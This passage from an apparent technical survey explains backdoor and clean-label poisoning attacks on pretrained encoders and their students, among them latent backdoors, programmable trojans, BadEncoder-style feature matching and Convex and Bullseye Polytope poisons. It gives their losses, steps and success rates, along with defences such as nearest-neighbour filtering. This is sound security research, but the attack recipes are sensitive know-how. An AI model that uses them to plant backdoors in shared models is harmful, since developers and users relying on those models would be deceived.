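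An exact collision would work with any head. The edit may achieve only a partial match, moving the trigger's features away from its own class and towards the reference's. To explain why this can still work, Ji and colleagues suggest that most heads are "pseudo-linear", meaning that their output moves between the two classes in proportion to the shift in features. This is plausible because heads are usually small, often a single layer. If they are right, a large enough shift would change the class whichever head the developer trained.

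They offer this as a possible explanation and did not measure how linear the heads were. The edit can fail even on an exactly linear head. By the earlier margin formula, a shift d in the trigger's features changes the lead of the reference's class by (w_r − w_a) · d, where w_r and w_a are the head's weights for that class and for the trigger's own. Suppose the edit raises two features by 3 each. The reference's class gains 4.5 if w_r − w_a is 1 and 0.5 on those features, but nothing if it is 1 and −1. The attack therefore relies on the student recognising the reference's class by the same features as the teacher. It probably does when the tasks are similar, but the attacker can't check.

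A head with several layers can also respond unevenly, which may be why the convolutional head resisted the attack best. Retraining the reused layers would also change d. Ji and colleagues doubt that more complicated heads would make a good defence. Such heads are hard to train on little data and need more computation, and they may still end up nearly linear if the true relation between features and classes is nearly linear.

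### Merging two people

Ji and colleagues' edit works only on one photograph and its noisy copies, but a person at a border gate can't choose the exact picture the camera takes. Dumford and Scheirer (*Backdooring Convolutional Neural Networks via Targeted Weight Perturbations*, 2018) therefore changed weights in selected layers of face-recognition networks so that the networks would misidentify the attacker's unaltered face. They then looked for modified networks that kept their original error rates for everyone else.

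In *Facial Misrecognition Systems*, Zehavi, Nitzan and Shamir (2023) attack systems that compare the features of two photographs and report a match if the features are close enough. Their attack requires no search. It applies a linear formula to the last weight matrix of the feature extractor, using only photographs of the people concerned.

A projection is a linear change that can merge two people. Let u be the unit vector pointing from one person's average features to the other's. Replacing every feature vector y with y − (u · y)u removes that direction, so the two averages become equal. The model in the experiments has 512 features, so 511 directions would remain for telling everyone else apart.

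After such an attack on Morgan Freeman and Scarlett Johansson, the system identified photographs of the two as the same person 98.47% of the time. A second version of the attack makes a system fail to match two photographs of the same person. Zehavi and colleagues applied it to ten celebrities in one model, and the success rate for each was at most 1.01% lower than when they attacked that person alone. In most experiments, accuracy on other people fell by less than 0.05%. Different attackers could therefore tamper with the same model one after another without knowing about each other. Because only the last layer changes, an attacker can also present the edited model as an ordinary fine-tuned version.

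### Latent backdoors

A latent backdoor makes a student assign any image that carries a small pattern to a class the teacher doesn't have yet. Yao, Li and colleagues describe the attack in *Regula Sub-rosa*, using the example of a future president. An attacker ties a trigger to each likely candidate in advance, and the winner's trigger starts to work when staff add the new president to their face-recognition system.

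The attacker needs at least one image of the target class, a set of other images resembling those the student will handle, and a reasonable guess at which layers the developer will freeze. The attack has five steps:

1. Replace the teacher's head with one that includes the target class, and retrain the teacher on the target images and the other images.
2. Compute a trigger pattern that gives other images features like those of the target class at a chosen layer K.
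3. Change the teacher's weights so that images with the trigger match the target class's features more closely.
4. Put the original head back, which removes the target class from the teacher's outputs.
5. Publish the teacher with instructions to freeze at least the first K layers.

The trigger is a square in the bottom right corner that covers 4% of the image. Write A(x) for image x with the square pasted on, and f_K for the features at layer K. The second step chooses the square's colours to minimise

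the sum of D(f_K(A(x)), f_K(x_r)) over all images x and all target images x_r,

where D is the mean squared difference. The third step keeps the square fixed and adjusts the weights. For an image x with correct label y, the loss is

J = ℓ(y, F(x)) + λ · D(f_K(A(x)), φ).

Here ℓ is the ordinary training loss for the teacher's output F(x), φ is the average feature vector of the target images, and λ sets the balance. The attacker reduces the same feature distance twice, first by changing pixels and then by changing weights.

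The developer completes the backdoor by training the student on clean photographs of the new president. The student's later layers learn to map features near φ to that person's name. An image with the trigger also produces features near φ, so the student gives it the same name. No training image carries the trigger, and testing the teacher's outputs cannot reveal the target class.

Yao and colleagues built students for four tasks. The teacher for the iris task was a face-recognition model, so the teacher's and student's tasks had little in common.

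| Student's task | Target images | Success | Success with one target image | Student's accuracy | Accuracy with a clean teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 5 classes | 45 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| US traffic signs, 17 classes | 50 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces, 65 people | 45 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises, 520 people | 3 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

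With a single target image, the attack did worst on the digit model, which has only four layers. Yao and colleagues suggest that larger networks leave more room to adjust the features, as Ji and colleagues argued. The face student lost 5.6 percentage points of accuracy, a drop that a developer comparing several teachers might notice. Yao and colleagues do not report how well the teachers still performed their original tasks after the attacker put the old heads back, which a developer could check before building anything.

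The attacker doesn't need many other images. For faces, 8 of the 31 available people were enough for 100% success, and two people gave 83.6%. But the attacker does need to compute the trigger pattern. On traffic signs, 100 random patterns all had success rates below 20%, because the weight changes work much better when the pattern already moves the features part of the way toward the target's. The attacker chooses only the trigger's shape and position here, whereas Gao and colleagues describe triggers in general as arbitrary patterns that the attacker can choose freely.

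The attack failed at early layers. The earliest usable layer was the last convolutional one for traffic signs and the first fully connected one for the other tasks. Yao and colleagues attribute the failure to the size of the earlier layers, which can have 25,000 values to match. Wang and colleagues had similar trouble copying features from early layers by changing pixels alone.

Three further tests used target images from a different source than the student's training data. For a traffic-sign student, the researchers photographed stop signs in the street with smartphones and achieved a 100% success rate. For an iris student with eight enrolled volunteers, they cropped the target's eyes out of five portraits found online and achieved 90.8%. For a student that recognises 13 politicians, they achieved 99.8% with ten portraits of one target. With a single image, the rates were 67.1%, 77.1% and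 90.0%, respectively. One teacher could hold triggers for three politicians with almost no loss, but with nine the success rate dropped to 60%. These tests show that the attacker's photographs can be rough, but not that a printed sticker on a real sign would work as a trigger.

### Three defences that failed against latent backdoors

Yao and colleagues tried existing defences on the face student. For each class, Neural Cleanse searches for a small pattern that would make the model assign every image to that class, and it treats an unusually small pattern as a sign of a backdoor. It can't examine the teacher because the teacher has no output for the target class. On the student, it reconstructed a pattern that looked very different from the real trigger. Yao and colleagues think it fails because it searches for a pattern that changes the class label, while the attack targets an internal layer.

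Fine-Pruning removes neurons that contribute little on clean images, then retrains the network to recover its accuracy. The attack's success began to fall only after the defender removed a quarter of the neurons. By the end, the student's accuracy was below 11.5%.

Blurring each input damages the trigger pattern, but it also damages the faces in the images. Blurring strong enough to cut the attack's success below 20% also reduced accuracy on clean images to below 65%. The only defence that worked was retraining the model from a layer early enough to include the one that holds the backdoor.

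### Choosing the target after deployment

With a latent backdoor, the attacker must choose a target class before publishing the teacher. *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2019, a different group from the 2018 one) removed this requirement. The attacker publishes the tampered teacher and keeps a matching generator network. Once a student is in use, the attacker feeds the generator a picture of the desired target, such as a guinea pig. The generator turns it into a small patch, which the attacker places on another image, such as one of a bird. Ideally, the student then responds as if it had received the guinea pig picture.

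The first half of the generator is a pre-trained network that reduces the target picture to a feature vector. The second half draws a patch that encodes this vector. The attacker trains the generator and the teacher together, so the teacher learns to decode the vector from the patches the generator draws. In each training example, the attacker places the patch at a random position on the image so that its position won't matter later.

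Write X for the image that carries the patch, Y for its label, X' for the target picture and Y' for its label. The tampered feature extractor is F', the generator is G and the teacher's original head is C, which stays fixed. W(X, G(X')) is the image with the patch in place. Training minimises

(1 − α) · ℓ(C(F'(X)), Y) + α · ℓ(C(F'(W(X, G(X')))), Y').

The first part keeps ordinary images correctly classified, and the second gives a patched image the target picture's label. The attacker trains on ImageNet alone, hoping that a code that works for a thousand everyday categories will also work for the student's categories. The method therefore requires no knowledge of the student, but it requires the teacher's full training data and enough computing power to retrain a large network.

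Ji, Liu and colleagues first tested three tampered teachers on ImageNet itself, where a random guess would be right 0.1% of the time.

| Teacher | Accuracy before tampering | Accuracy after | Patched images given the target's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 73.4% | 72.4% | 50.3% |
| ResNet50 | 76.2% | 73.9% | 37.6% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.8% | 69.3% | 31.0% |

The teacher's mistakes limit these rates, because a target picture it can't recognise makes a poor template. VGG16 learned the code best and lost the least accuracy. Ji, Liu and colleagues attribute this to its greater redundancy and recommend smaller models to developers worried about tampering.

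A student built on the tampered VGG16 to recognise five kinds of flower was 91.6% accurate on ordinary pictures, almost the same as with a clean teacher. Patches made from pictures of another flower produced that flower's label 38.2% of the time, compared with 3.1% with a clean teacher, so the tampering caused the effect. It is less clear how much control the attacker had, because a patch that scrambled the features, so that the student always chose one of the four wrong flowers at random, would produce the target label 25% of the time. When the developer retrained the whole student, the attack's success rate fell to 18.2%.

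This weak result may be due to the loss, which trains the tampered teacher to give the patched image the right ImageNet label but not to match the target picture's features. Two images can get the same label from the old head and still have features that a new head separates.

### Feature-matching backdoors since 2024

Latent backdoors begin with a labelled training step, which doesn't suit self-supervised encoders. BadEncoder, the 2021 attack by Jia, Liu and Gong, expresses the attacker's aims in features alone, and later attacks have built on it. Let f be the clean encoder, f' the tampered one, x + δ an image with the trigger and z_r the features of the reference images. The attacker minimises

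−(average of cos(f'(x + δ), z_r)) − λ · (average of cos(f'(x), f(x))).

The first term gives triggered images the reference's features, and the second keeps the features of clean images as they were.

BadEncoder succeeds almost every time, but its trigger is a visible patch. The collision also makes triggered images detectable, because the encoder gives them all nearly the same features, which form a cluster apart from those of ordinary images. Beatrix, a detector that looks for unusual features, distinguishes triggered images from ordinary ones with about 97% accuracy.

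Wang, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *DSBA*, tried to hide both the trigger and the cluster. A generator makes a faint perturbation for each image, usually changing each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, and training alternates between the generator and the encoder. An extra loss term makes the features of triggered images match the overall distribution of clean images' features. Across nine combinations of training data and student task, the attack succeeded 93.1% to 99.7% of the time, and the students' accuracy stayed within three percentage points of that with a clean encoder. Beatrix's accuracy fell below 50%, no better than guessing. Neural Cleanse and DECREE, which searches for triggers in the encoder itself, also failed.

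This attack still relies mostly on feature matching. When Wang, Hasan and colleagues removed the two-part loss above from the encoder's training, the attack's success rate fell from 99.7% to 51.3%. It probably didn't fall further because the generator was still trained to match the reference's features. The student's accuracy on clean images also fell, from 84.2% to 60.3%, because nothing kept the clean features in place.

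The same approach has also been used against models other than classifiers. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) includes BadVision among its test cases, an attack on the image encoder of an image-captioning system. When the trigger is present, the system describes an aeroplane on a runway, whatever the picture shows. A survey, *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), treats attacks that move triggered inputs into a target class's region of feature space as a separate category.

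NeuBA, a variant for text models, needs no reference input. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (2023) explains that it ties each trigger to an arbitrary feature vector fixed in advance. After the developer fine-tunes the student, the attacker submits a few triggered inputs to find out which class each vector leads to. As in Rezaei and Liu's single-neuron attack, the attacker needs no example of any class but can't choose which classes the triggers lead to.

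Other recent work tries to make the collision survive fine-tuning. In *Model Supply Chain Poisoning* (2024), the attacker first optimises the trigger on the clean teacher so that triggered images already resemble the reference images there, then trains the tampered teacher to bring them even closer. Latent backdoors use the same two stages, but in this attack the first stage is also meant to help the collision last. The initial resemblance doesn't depend on the tampered weights, so it should remain after fine-tuning erases the tampering, provided that fine-tuning preserves the clean teacher's features.

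In November 2026, Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in *Poison-then-Hide*, reported that matching features in advance is not enough when the developer retrains the whole encoder. On aerial photographs, with a ResNet50 encoder, latent backdoors succeeded 2.3% of the time after full fine-tuning, and NeuBA 7.5%. Their own attack reached 87.1%. It has three stages:

1. The attacker fine-tunes ten copies of the clean encoder to imitate what a developer might do. A single faint pattern, limited to 8 brightness levels, then serves as the trigger. The attacker optimises it to produce the chosen class in those copies but not in the original.
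2. The attacker trains the encoder on the trigger and, at the same time, on a task like the student's.
3. Further training suppresses the trigger's effect until some other class leads the chosen one by at least 2 in the logits. The published encoder then looks clean.

The loss for the trigger is based on the class that the imitation students output and has no term for feature distance. When Jin and colleagues used a trigger optimised only for feature collision in the same procedure, fine-tuning largely erased its effect. The second stage also matters, because the trigger worked more often after fine-tuning when the encoder had learned the ordinary task better before release. Jin and colleagues think this is because the backdoor then shares the features that the developer's training preserves, but they have not established how fine-tuning reactivates it.

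They also tested students whose aerial photographs came from a different collection than the attacker's. The table excludes images whose true class was the attacker's, and counts a success only if adding the trigger changed the prediction to the attacker's class.

| Encoder | Poison-then-Hide | Best earlier targeted attack | Latent backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 87.5% | 17.9% | 0.1% |
| CLIP | 48.9% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
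| DINOv2 | 39.7% | 5.3% | 0.9% |

Latent backdoors do poorly in the comparison. Their designers assumed that the developer would freeze the layers holding the trigger. The newer encoders resist attack better than ResNet50, though far from completely.

This more durable attack is less flexible than the programmable trojan, because the attacker must again know roughly what the student will do and which class to target, and must have training images similar to the student's. In one test, the attacker prepared the encoder on photographs of house numbers. The trigger changed 45.2% of predictions when the student also learned from house numbers, but only 0.04% when it learned from handwritten digits, although the ten classes were the same. A specialised detector, CLIP-Inspector, identified all five tampered CLIP encoders and reduced the attack's success to 2.2%, but it works only on CLIP models.

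## Poisoning the student's training images

An attacker who gets a picture into a student's training set can make the student misclassify a chosen input without altering either the teacher or that input. Shafahi and colleagues published such an attack in 2018, which made the term "feature collision" common. The attacker chooses an input for the student to misclassify, such as a particular photograph of a fish, and alters a picture of a dog so that its features match those of the fish. The altered picture, called a poison, still looks like a dog, so a person labeling the training set will correctly label it a dog. When the student learns to classify the poison as a dog, it tends to classify the fish as a dog too.

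The attacker needs the teacher's weights but doesn't need to know the rest of the training data or control the labels. Leaving the poison on a website and waiting for an automated collector to pick it up may be enough. Researchers call this kind of attack clean-label poisoning, and according to *MetaPoison* (2020), feature collision was then the dominant method.

### Making the poison

In this attack, the reference image x_r is also the input that the student should misclassify. The attacker starts from a base image x_b of the desired class and solves

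minimise ‖f(x) − f(x_r)‖² + β · ‖x − x_b‖²,

where f gives the features at the last layer before the head. As in Lei and colleagues' loss, one term rewards a close feature match and the other a small change to the picture. A larger β favours the small change.

Shafahi and colleagues solve this by repeating two steps, a method known as forward-backward splitting. The forward step moves the picture a short way in the direction that reduces the feature distance:

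x̂ = x − λ · (gradient of ‖f(x) − f(x_r)‖²), where λ is the step size.

The backward step then pulls the result back towards the base image:

new x = (x̂ + λβ · x_b) / (1 + λβ).

For example, if λβ is 0.25, the new picture is 80% x̂ and 20% base image. Only the forward step has to run the network.

### Why one poison can be enough

Suppose a head tells fish from dogs by computing a score from two features, h_1 and h_2, with a positive score meaning fish. The training set has fish at (2, 0) and (3, 1) and dogs at (−2, 0) and (−3, 1). The score s = h_1 classifies all four correctly and gives the reference image, a fish at (2, 3), a score of 2.

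The attacker now adds a poison with features (1.8, 2.9) and the label "dog". The old head scores it 1.8, which misclassifies it as a fish, and training will push the head to correct this error. The score s = h_1 − h_2 fits all five images, giving 2 to both fish, −2 and −4 to the dogs and −1.1 to the poison. The boundary has turned by 45 degrees, and the reference image now scores −1, so the student classifies it as a dog. Training doesn't prevent this because the reference image is not in the training set.

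Other heads would fit the same five images, and some would still classify the reference image correctly. The margin bound for linear heads guarantees that the attack works when the reference image is closer to the poison than the poison is to the new boundary. Here those distances are 0.22 and 0.78.

Shafahi and colleagues tested this on a student that distinguished dogs from fish, with a frozen InceptionV3 teacher and 900 training pictures of each class. For each of 1,099 test pictures, they used that picture as the reference image, planted one poison and trained a new head. The attack succeeded every time, and the student's median confidence in the wrong class was 99.6%. An earlier method by Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang had succeeded 57% of the time on the same task. On average, the student's accuracy on other pictures fell by only 0.2 percentage points and the boundary turned by 23 degrees.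 The success rate was still 100% when each pixel of the poison could change by at most 2 brightness levels.

The perfect score depends on the head fitting every training image, including the poison. This head had 2,048 weights and only 1,801 images to fit. Shafahi and colleagues warn that such a result is not generally possible.

### When the developer retrains every layer

A single poison failed when the researchers retrained the whole network. They took a small version of AlexNet, an early image network, already trained on CIFAR-10, and trained it for ten more rounds on the same data plus the poison. The boundary hardly moved, but the earlier layers changed until the poison's features were back among those of its own class, while the reference image's features stayed where they were. The collision had relied on a flaw in the earlier layers, and training on the correctly labelled poison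 corrected it.

To prevent this, the attacker makes about 50 poisons from different base images and blends a faint copy of the reference image into each, at up to 30% opacity. It is then hard for the network to learn features that separate the reference image from all the poisons, so the reference image moves into the wrong class with them. With 50 poisons, about 60% of attempts to have a bird classified as a dog succeeded. For aeroplanes classified as frogs, the success rate was 53% for random reference images and 70% for the 50 aeroplanes that the clean network had classified correctly but with the least confidence. The attack failed without the blending, without the feature matching, or when all the poisons were made from one base image.

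### Surrounding the reference image

These attacks assume that the attacker has the exact feature extractor, since a match in one network often fails in another. In *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2019) tried making poisons that matched the reference image in many networks at once. The poisons began to look like the reference image, and in one case a fish's tail appeared in a picture of a hook.

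Their alternative, Convex Polytope, requires less of each poison. The poisons only have to surround the reference image in feature space, so that its features are a weighted average of theirs:

f(x_r) = c_1 f(p_1) + … + c_k f(p_k), where the weights c_j are not negative and add up to 1.

If the reference image's features are a weighted average of the poisons' features, any linear head that puts all the poisons in one class must put the reference image there too. The difference between that class's score and any rival's is a linear function of the features plus a constant, so its value at the reference image is the same weighted average of its values at the poisons. Those values are all positive, so their average is too. Zhu and colleagues also prove the converse, that if the reference image lies outside the region the poisons enclose in feature space, some linear head separates it from them.

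The attacker doesn't have the student's extractor, so the attack uses m substitute networks trained on similar data. It minimises

½ · sum over networks i of ‖f_i(x_r) − (c_i1 f_i(p_1) + … + c_ik f_i(p_k))‖² / ‖f_i(x_r)‖²,

with a limit on how much each poison may change. The weights can differ from network to network. Zhu and colleagues planted five altered ships among 500 training images so that the student would classify a chosen frog as a ship. They used 18 substitute networks and tested students built on eight extractors, two of them of designs that the attacker had not used. With a frozen extractor, Convex Polytope succeeded about half the time or more in most cases, while plain feature collision never exceeded 50%. With full fine-tuning, Convex Polytope almost always failed until the researchers surrounded the reference image at several layers at once.

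Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, point out that the Convex Polytope loss reaches zero as soon as the reference image is just inside the enclosed region. Any small difference in the student's extractor can then push it out again. They fixed every weight at 1/k, so the loss keeps falling until the reference image is at the centre of the poisons:

minimise the sum over networks i of ‖f_i(x_r) − (f_i(p_1) + … + f_i(p_k))/k‖² / ‖f_i(x_r)‖².

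Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the calculation, which had taken 15 of the 17 hours needed to make five poisons. In its stronger form, Bullseye Polytope beat Convex Polytope by about 7 percentage points on frozen extractors and 27 points under full fine-tuning, and took roughly a twelfth of the time. Aghakhani and colleagues also tried nine sets of unequal fixed weights. The attack generally did worse as the weights became more unequal, so the gain comes from centring.

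However, the guarantee holds only if the student classifies the poisons as labelled, and with five poisons it did so for 84% of them. Most failures occurred when the training set contained correctly labelled pictures very similar to the reference image. Allowing larger changes to the poisons didn't help in these cases, but adding more poisons did. The success rate was 28% with three poisons and 58% with ten.

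A real object rarely looks exactly like the photograph an attacker used to make the poisons. Aghakhani and colleagues therefore centred the poisons on the average features of five photographs of the same car from different angles. With a frozen feature extractor, this raised the attack's success rate on unseen angles by more than 16 percentage points, to just under 50%, without extra poisons.

### A comparison under common conditions

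The original experiments differed in almost everything, including the network, the number of poisons and how much each could be altered. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first reproduced them, with 92% success for feature collision under full fine-tuning and 88% for Convex Polytope with a frozen extractor, and then changed one condition at a time.

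Feature collision's success rate fell to 4% when the student used ResNet-18 instead of the small AlexNet, and to 7% when poisons could change by at most 8 brightness levels. Convex Polytope still succeeded 80% of the time under the same limit. The original feature-collision attack had no fixed limit, and it distorted some poisons so much that a cat was no longer recognisable. Mirroring the reference image reduced the success rate to 7% for feature collision and 40% for Convex Polytope. With common training practices (a standard optimiser and randomly cropped and flipped images), the rate fell to 51% for feature collision and to either 12% or 19% for Convex Polytope (the paper gives both figures).

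The researchers then compared the attacks on equal terms, with frozen extractors, a limit of 8 brightness levels and 100 trials each. On CIFAR-10, the attacker planted 25 poisons among 2,500 images. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the attacker planted 250 poisons.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, known extractor | CIFAR-10, unknown extractor | Tiny ImageNet, known extractor | Tiny ImageNet, unknown extractor |
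|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 49% | 2% |
| Convex Polytope | 33% | 7% | 14% | 1% |
| Bullseye Polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 100% | 10.5% |

Bullseye Polytope is clearly the strongest attack when the attacker has the student's extractor. Both polytope attacks were designed for attackers who don't have it, but in that setting they hardly beat feature collision on CIFAR-10. One reason is that each attacker in this test had only one network to work with, instead of 12 or 18.

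Giving the attacker several networks and more poisons changed the ranking. With 250 poisons on CIFAR-10, feature collision succeeded 69% of the time against unknown extractors, compared with 37% for Convex Polytope. But each class has only 250 training images. When Schwarzschild and colleagues searched Google for pictures of each CIFAR-10 class, no single source supplied more than 14 of the first 100 results, so they consider even 25 poisons a large number.

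Feature collision's 22% success rate is far below the 100% that Shafahi and colleagues reported for a frozen teacher. The small images probably account for part of the gap, since a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 pixel values to adjust. Random cropping also changes a poison's features each time the student trains on it.

### Filtering by nearest neighbours

A successful poison has the label of one class and the features of another, which gives the developer a way to find it. *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks* (Peri, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) proposes a filter that finds each training image's k nearest neighbours in feature space and discards the image before training if its label isn't the most common one among those neighbours. In the two-feature example, the poison's two nearest neighbours are both fish, so the filter would remove it.

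The poisons are also close to one another and share a label, so they can outvote the real images around them when k is small. If k is more than twice the number of poisons, they can't form a majority. The developer doesn't know how many poisons there are, so Peri and colleagues recommend setting k to between one and two times the size of a class. With much larger values, the defense discards too many good images.

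The filter was tested only on sets of poisons that had fooled an unprotected student. It removed 799 of 800 feature-collision poisons, along with 0.6% of the clean images, and all 510 Convex Polytope poisons, along with 4.3% of the clean images. Every attack failed. The filter worked less well when the reference image's class had few training examples, but duplicating those examples before filtering restored most of its effect.

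Aghakhani and colleagues ran the same filter against both polytope attacks, with 50 training images per class. The attacker did not try to evade the filter.

| Neighbours checked | Convex Polytope, 5 poisons | Bullseye Polytope, 5 poisons | Convex Polytope, 10 poisons | Bullseye Polytope, 10 poisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 37.3% | 42.5% | 51.3% | 57.8% |
| 1 | 6.8% | 20.5% | 14.0% | 49.3% |
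| 10 | 0.3% | 0% | 2.3% | 26.5% |
| 22 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |

These results fit the rule about twice the number of poisons. The filter did worse when the reference image belonged to none of the student's classes. With flower pictures as reference images, the attack still succeeded 66% of the time when the filter checked 50 neighbours, because there was no large group of other images nearby to outvote the poisons. To stop the attack completely, the filter had to check more than 150 neighbours, and it then also removed about 45 clean images out of 500. The poisons also usually survived the filter when they outnumbered the real images of the reference image's class.

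### Tests from 2025 and 2026

Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, repeated the attacks with 500 poisons in CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, against a ResNet-18 extractor known to the attacker. Across three limits on how much the poison images could be altered, feature collision succeeded in 15% to 35% of trials and Bullseye Polytope in 95% to 100%. The nearest-neighbour filter removed fewer than half of the poisons but reduced Bullseye Polytope's success rate to between 0% and 20%, so the attack apparently needs most of its poisons to survive.

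SAGE, Han and colleagues' own filter, starts from 22 training images that an expert has checked: two clean images from each of the ten classes and two poisons. It compares every other image with these and discards those that resemble the poisons more than the clean images. It found about 98% or more of the poisons from both attacks and reduced the attacks' success to zero, while removing at most 2% of the training set. The difficulty is finding the first two poisons. Han and colleagues cite a study in which professional inspectors missed over 86% of poisons of this general type.

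Average success rates also hide large differences between reference images. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, trained clean models many times and recorded how consistently they classified each test image correctly. On students with a frozen ResNet-18, both feature collision and Bullseye Polytope succeeded much less often against the most consistently classified images. Shafahi and colleagues similarly had more success against aeroplane images that were classified with less confidence. When another network was trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, Bullseye Polytope never succeeded against the most consistently classified images, but succeeded about two thirds of the time against the least consistent. On Tiny ImageNet, consistency did not reliably predict success.

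ResNet-18 is much smaller than the encoders many developers now start from, so these results provide little direct evidence about fine-tuning a large one. *Secure Transfer Learning* (2025) covers poisoned training sets for students built on public encoders, but it also uses ResNet-18 by default, and its attacks rely on triggers. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) concerns a large encoder, but the attacker plants captioned images in the teacher's training data.

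Collision poisons would probably work on a student that trains a head on a large, frozen public encoder, provided that small changes to a picture can move its features far enough. The argument about frozen extractors doesn't depend on their size, and Bullseye Polytope did best when the attacker had the exact extractor, which a public encoder provides. Large encoders also tend to produce long feature vectors, such as DINOv3's 4,096 values, so a head trained on a few hundred pictures has more than enough weights to fit a poison.

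## What fine-tuning does to the attacks

Two inputs that collide in a frozen encoder also collide in every student model built on it. But many developers retrain some or all of the encoder, so the student computes its features with weights the attacker has never seen. Experimental results on such students seem to conflict, with some attacks failing completely and others working almost as well as before. Both outcomes are possible because an attack can still work after a large change in the features, as long as both inputs' features change in the same way.

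### Drift

Write f_T(x) for the feature vector the teacher gives an input x, and f_S(x) for the one the retrained student gives it. The difference between them is the drift, D(x), so

f_S(x) = f_T(x) + D(x).

(Earlier formulas used D for a distance. Here it always means drift.) Subtracting this equation for the reference image x_r from the one for the altered image x' gives

f_S(x') − f_S(x_r) = [f_T(x') − f_T(x_r)] + [D(x') − D(x_r)].

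The first bracket is the gap the attacker left when copying the features on the teacher. The second is the difference between the two images' drifts, so any drift they share cancels out, however large.

In the two-feature student from the first section, the reference image had features (3, 1) and the attacker's copy had (2.4, 1.5), so the gap was (−0.6, 0.5), with length 0.78. If retraining adds (5, −1) to both, the features become (8, 0) and (7.4, 0.5), and the gap does not change. The attack still works, even though both vectors have moved by 5.1, more than the original length of either.

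Now suppose retraining adds (0.5, −0.5) to the reference and (−0.5, 0.5) to the copy. Each moves by 0.71, but in opposite directions, so the gap between them grows to (−1.6, 1.5), with length 2.19. If the head keeps its old weights, it still assigns the reference, now at (3.5, 0.5), to class 1. The copy, now at (1.9, 2.0), scores 3.8 for class 1 and 4.0 for class 2, so the attack fails. The drift was only a seventh as large as in the first case.

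By the triangle inequality, the student is certain to give both images the same class if

‖f_T(x') − f_T(x_r)‖ + ‖D(x') − D(x_r)‖ < r,

where r is the safe radius of the retrained student. A closer copy on the teacher leaves more room for drift, and so does a reference image that the student classifies by a wide margin.

How much the drifts differ depends on which layers the developer retrains. If these all come after the layer where the features collide exactly, they receive identical inputs for both images, so the drifts at every later layer are identical too. Retraining layers before the collision is more damaging to the attack. Take a single linear layer with f_T(x) = Ax, and suppose retraining changes A to A + E. Then D(x) = Ex, and

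D(x') − D(x_r) = E(x' − x_r).

The altered image still looks like its source, so x' − x_r is about as large as the difference between two unrelated pictures. The attacker chose x' so that this difference lies in directions that A maps nearly to zero. E need not do the same, so even a small E can separate the two images.

*Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) makes an assumption much more favourable to the attacker, that each of a fine-tuned student's logits is roughly a weighted sum of the teacher's logits. If that were exactly true, the student's logits would be M · f_T(x) for some matrix M, where f_T(x) now stands for the teacher's logits. The drift would then depend only on f_T(x), so two inputs with equal teacher logits would have equal drifts no matter how far the weights had moved. In practice, a student often learns distinctions that the teacher's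 logits don't contain, so the assumption can only be approximate.

### Altered images against retrained students

Wang and colleagues attacked three students with retrained layers. The ants-and-bees student has the same rate in both columns because it has only two classes, so every error is also a targeted success.

| Student | Layers retrained | Training | Classes | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
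|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic signs | Last 6 of 16 | 39,209 images, 50 rounds | 43 | 43.7% | 95.35% |
| Flowers | All 50 | 6,149 images, 150 rounds, learning rate 0.01 | 102 | 1.1% | 37.25% |
| Ants and bees | All 18 | About 240 images, 25 rounds, learning rate 0.001 | 2 | 87.4% | 87.4% |

The traffic-sign student has no drift at layer 10, the last frozen layer, and the attack worked best when it copied that layer. Success fell at earlier layers, which are harder to copy, and at later ones, which the developer had retrained. The 43.7% therefore mostly reflects how hard it is to copy a middle layer closely. On the face student, whose teacher also has 16 layers, copying layer 10 succeeded about 1% of the time. The traffic-sign attack probably did better in part because it allowed larger changes to the image. Wang and colleagues give the limit on these changes as 0.01 in one place and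 0.005 in another, compared with 0.003 for faces.

For the flower student, the attack's success rate was low whichever layer it copied. The rate was close to the 1% expected from choosing at random among the other 101 classes, so the attacker had no control over which class the student predicted. The attack still made the student misclassify more than a third of the images.

The ants-and-bees result looks like a contradiction, since the developer retrained every layer there too and the attack did almost as well as on the frozen version (88.0%). The number of classes explains part of the difference, so the flower student's untargeted rate of 37.25% is a fairer comparison than its targeted rate. Using the untargeted rate reduces the difference from 86 percentage points to 50, which is still large, especially as the ants-and-bees attack used a third of the perturbation budget.

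Wang and colleagues attribute the result to the short training and low learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. The flower student processed about 920,000 images during training, counting repeats. The ants-and-bees student processed about 6,000, with a learning rate a tenth as high. The flower task also called for more change, because the teacher's features suited it so poorly that training everything more than doubled accuracy compared with training the head alone. Retraining everything brought no such gain for ants and bees, and Wang and colleagues note that the tutorial they followed indicated higher accuracy for training the head alone. The two students also had different teachers, ResNet50 and ResNet18, so the comparison can't show how much each factor contributed.

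### Generated perturbations after fine-tuning

Lei and colleagues let the developer fine-tune the encoder together with the head on STL10, then attacked the result with generators trained on three sets of images. On five of the six encoders they tested, targeted success averaged more than 99%. On the sixth, ReSSL, it averaged 84.3%. Their results for the frozen version of the same encoder show what fine-tuning changed:

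| Generator trained on | ReSSL, frozen | ReSSL, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.9% | 70.7% |
| STL10 | 100.0% | 85.0% |
| ANIMALS10 | 100.0% | 97.1% |

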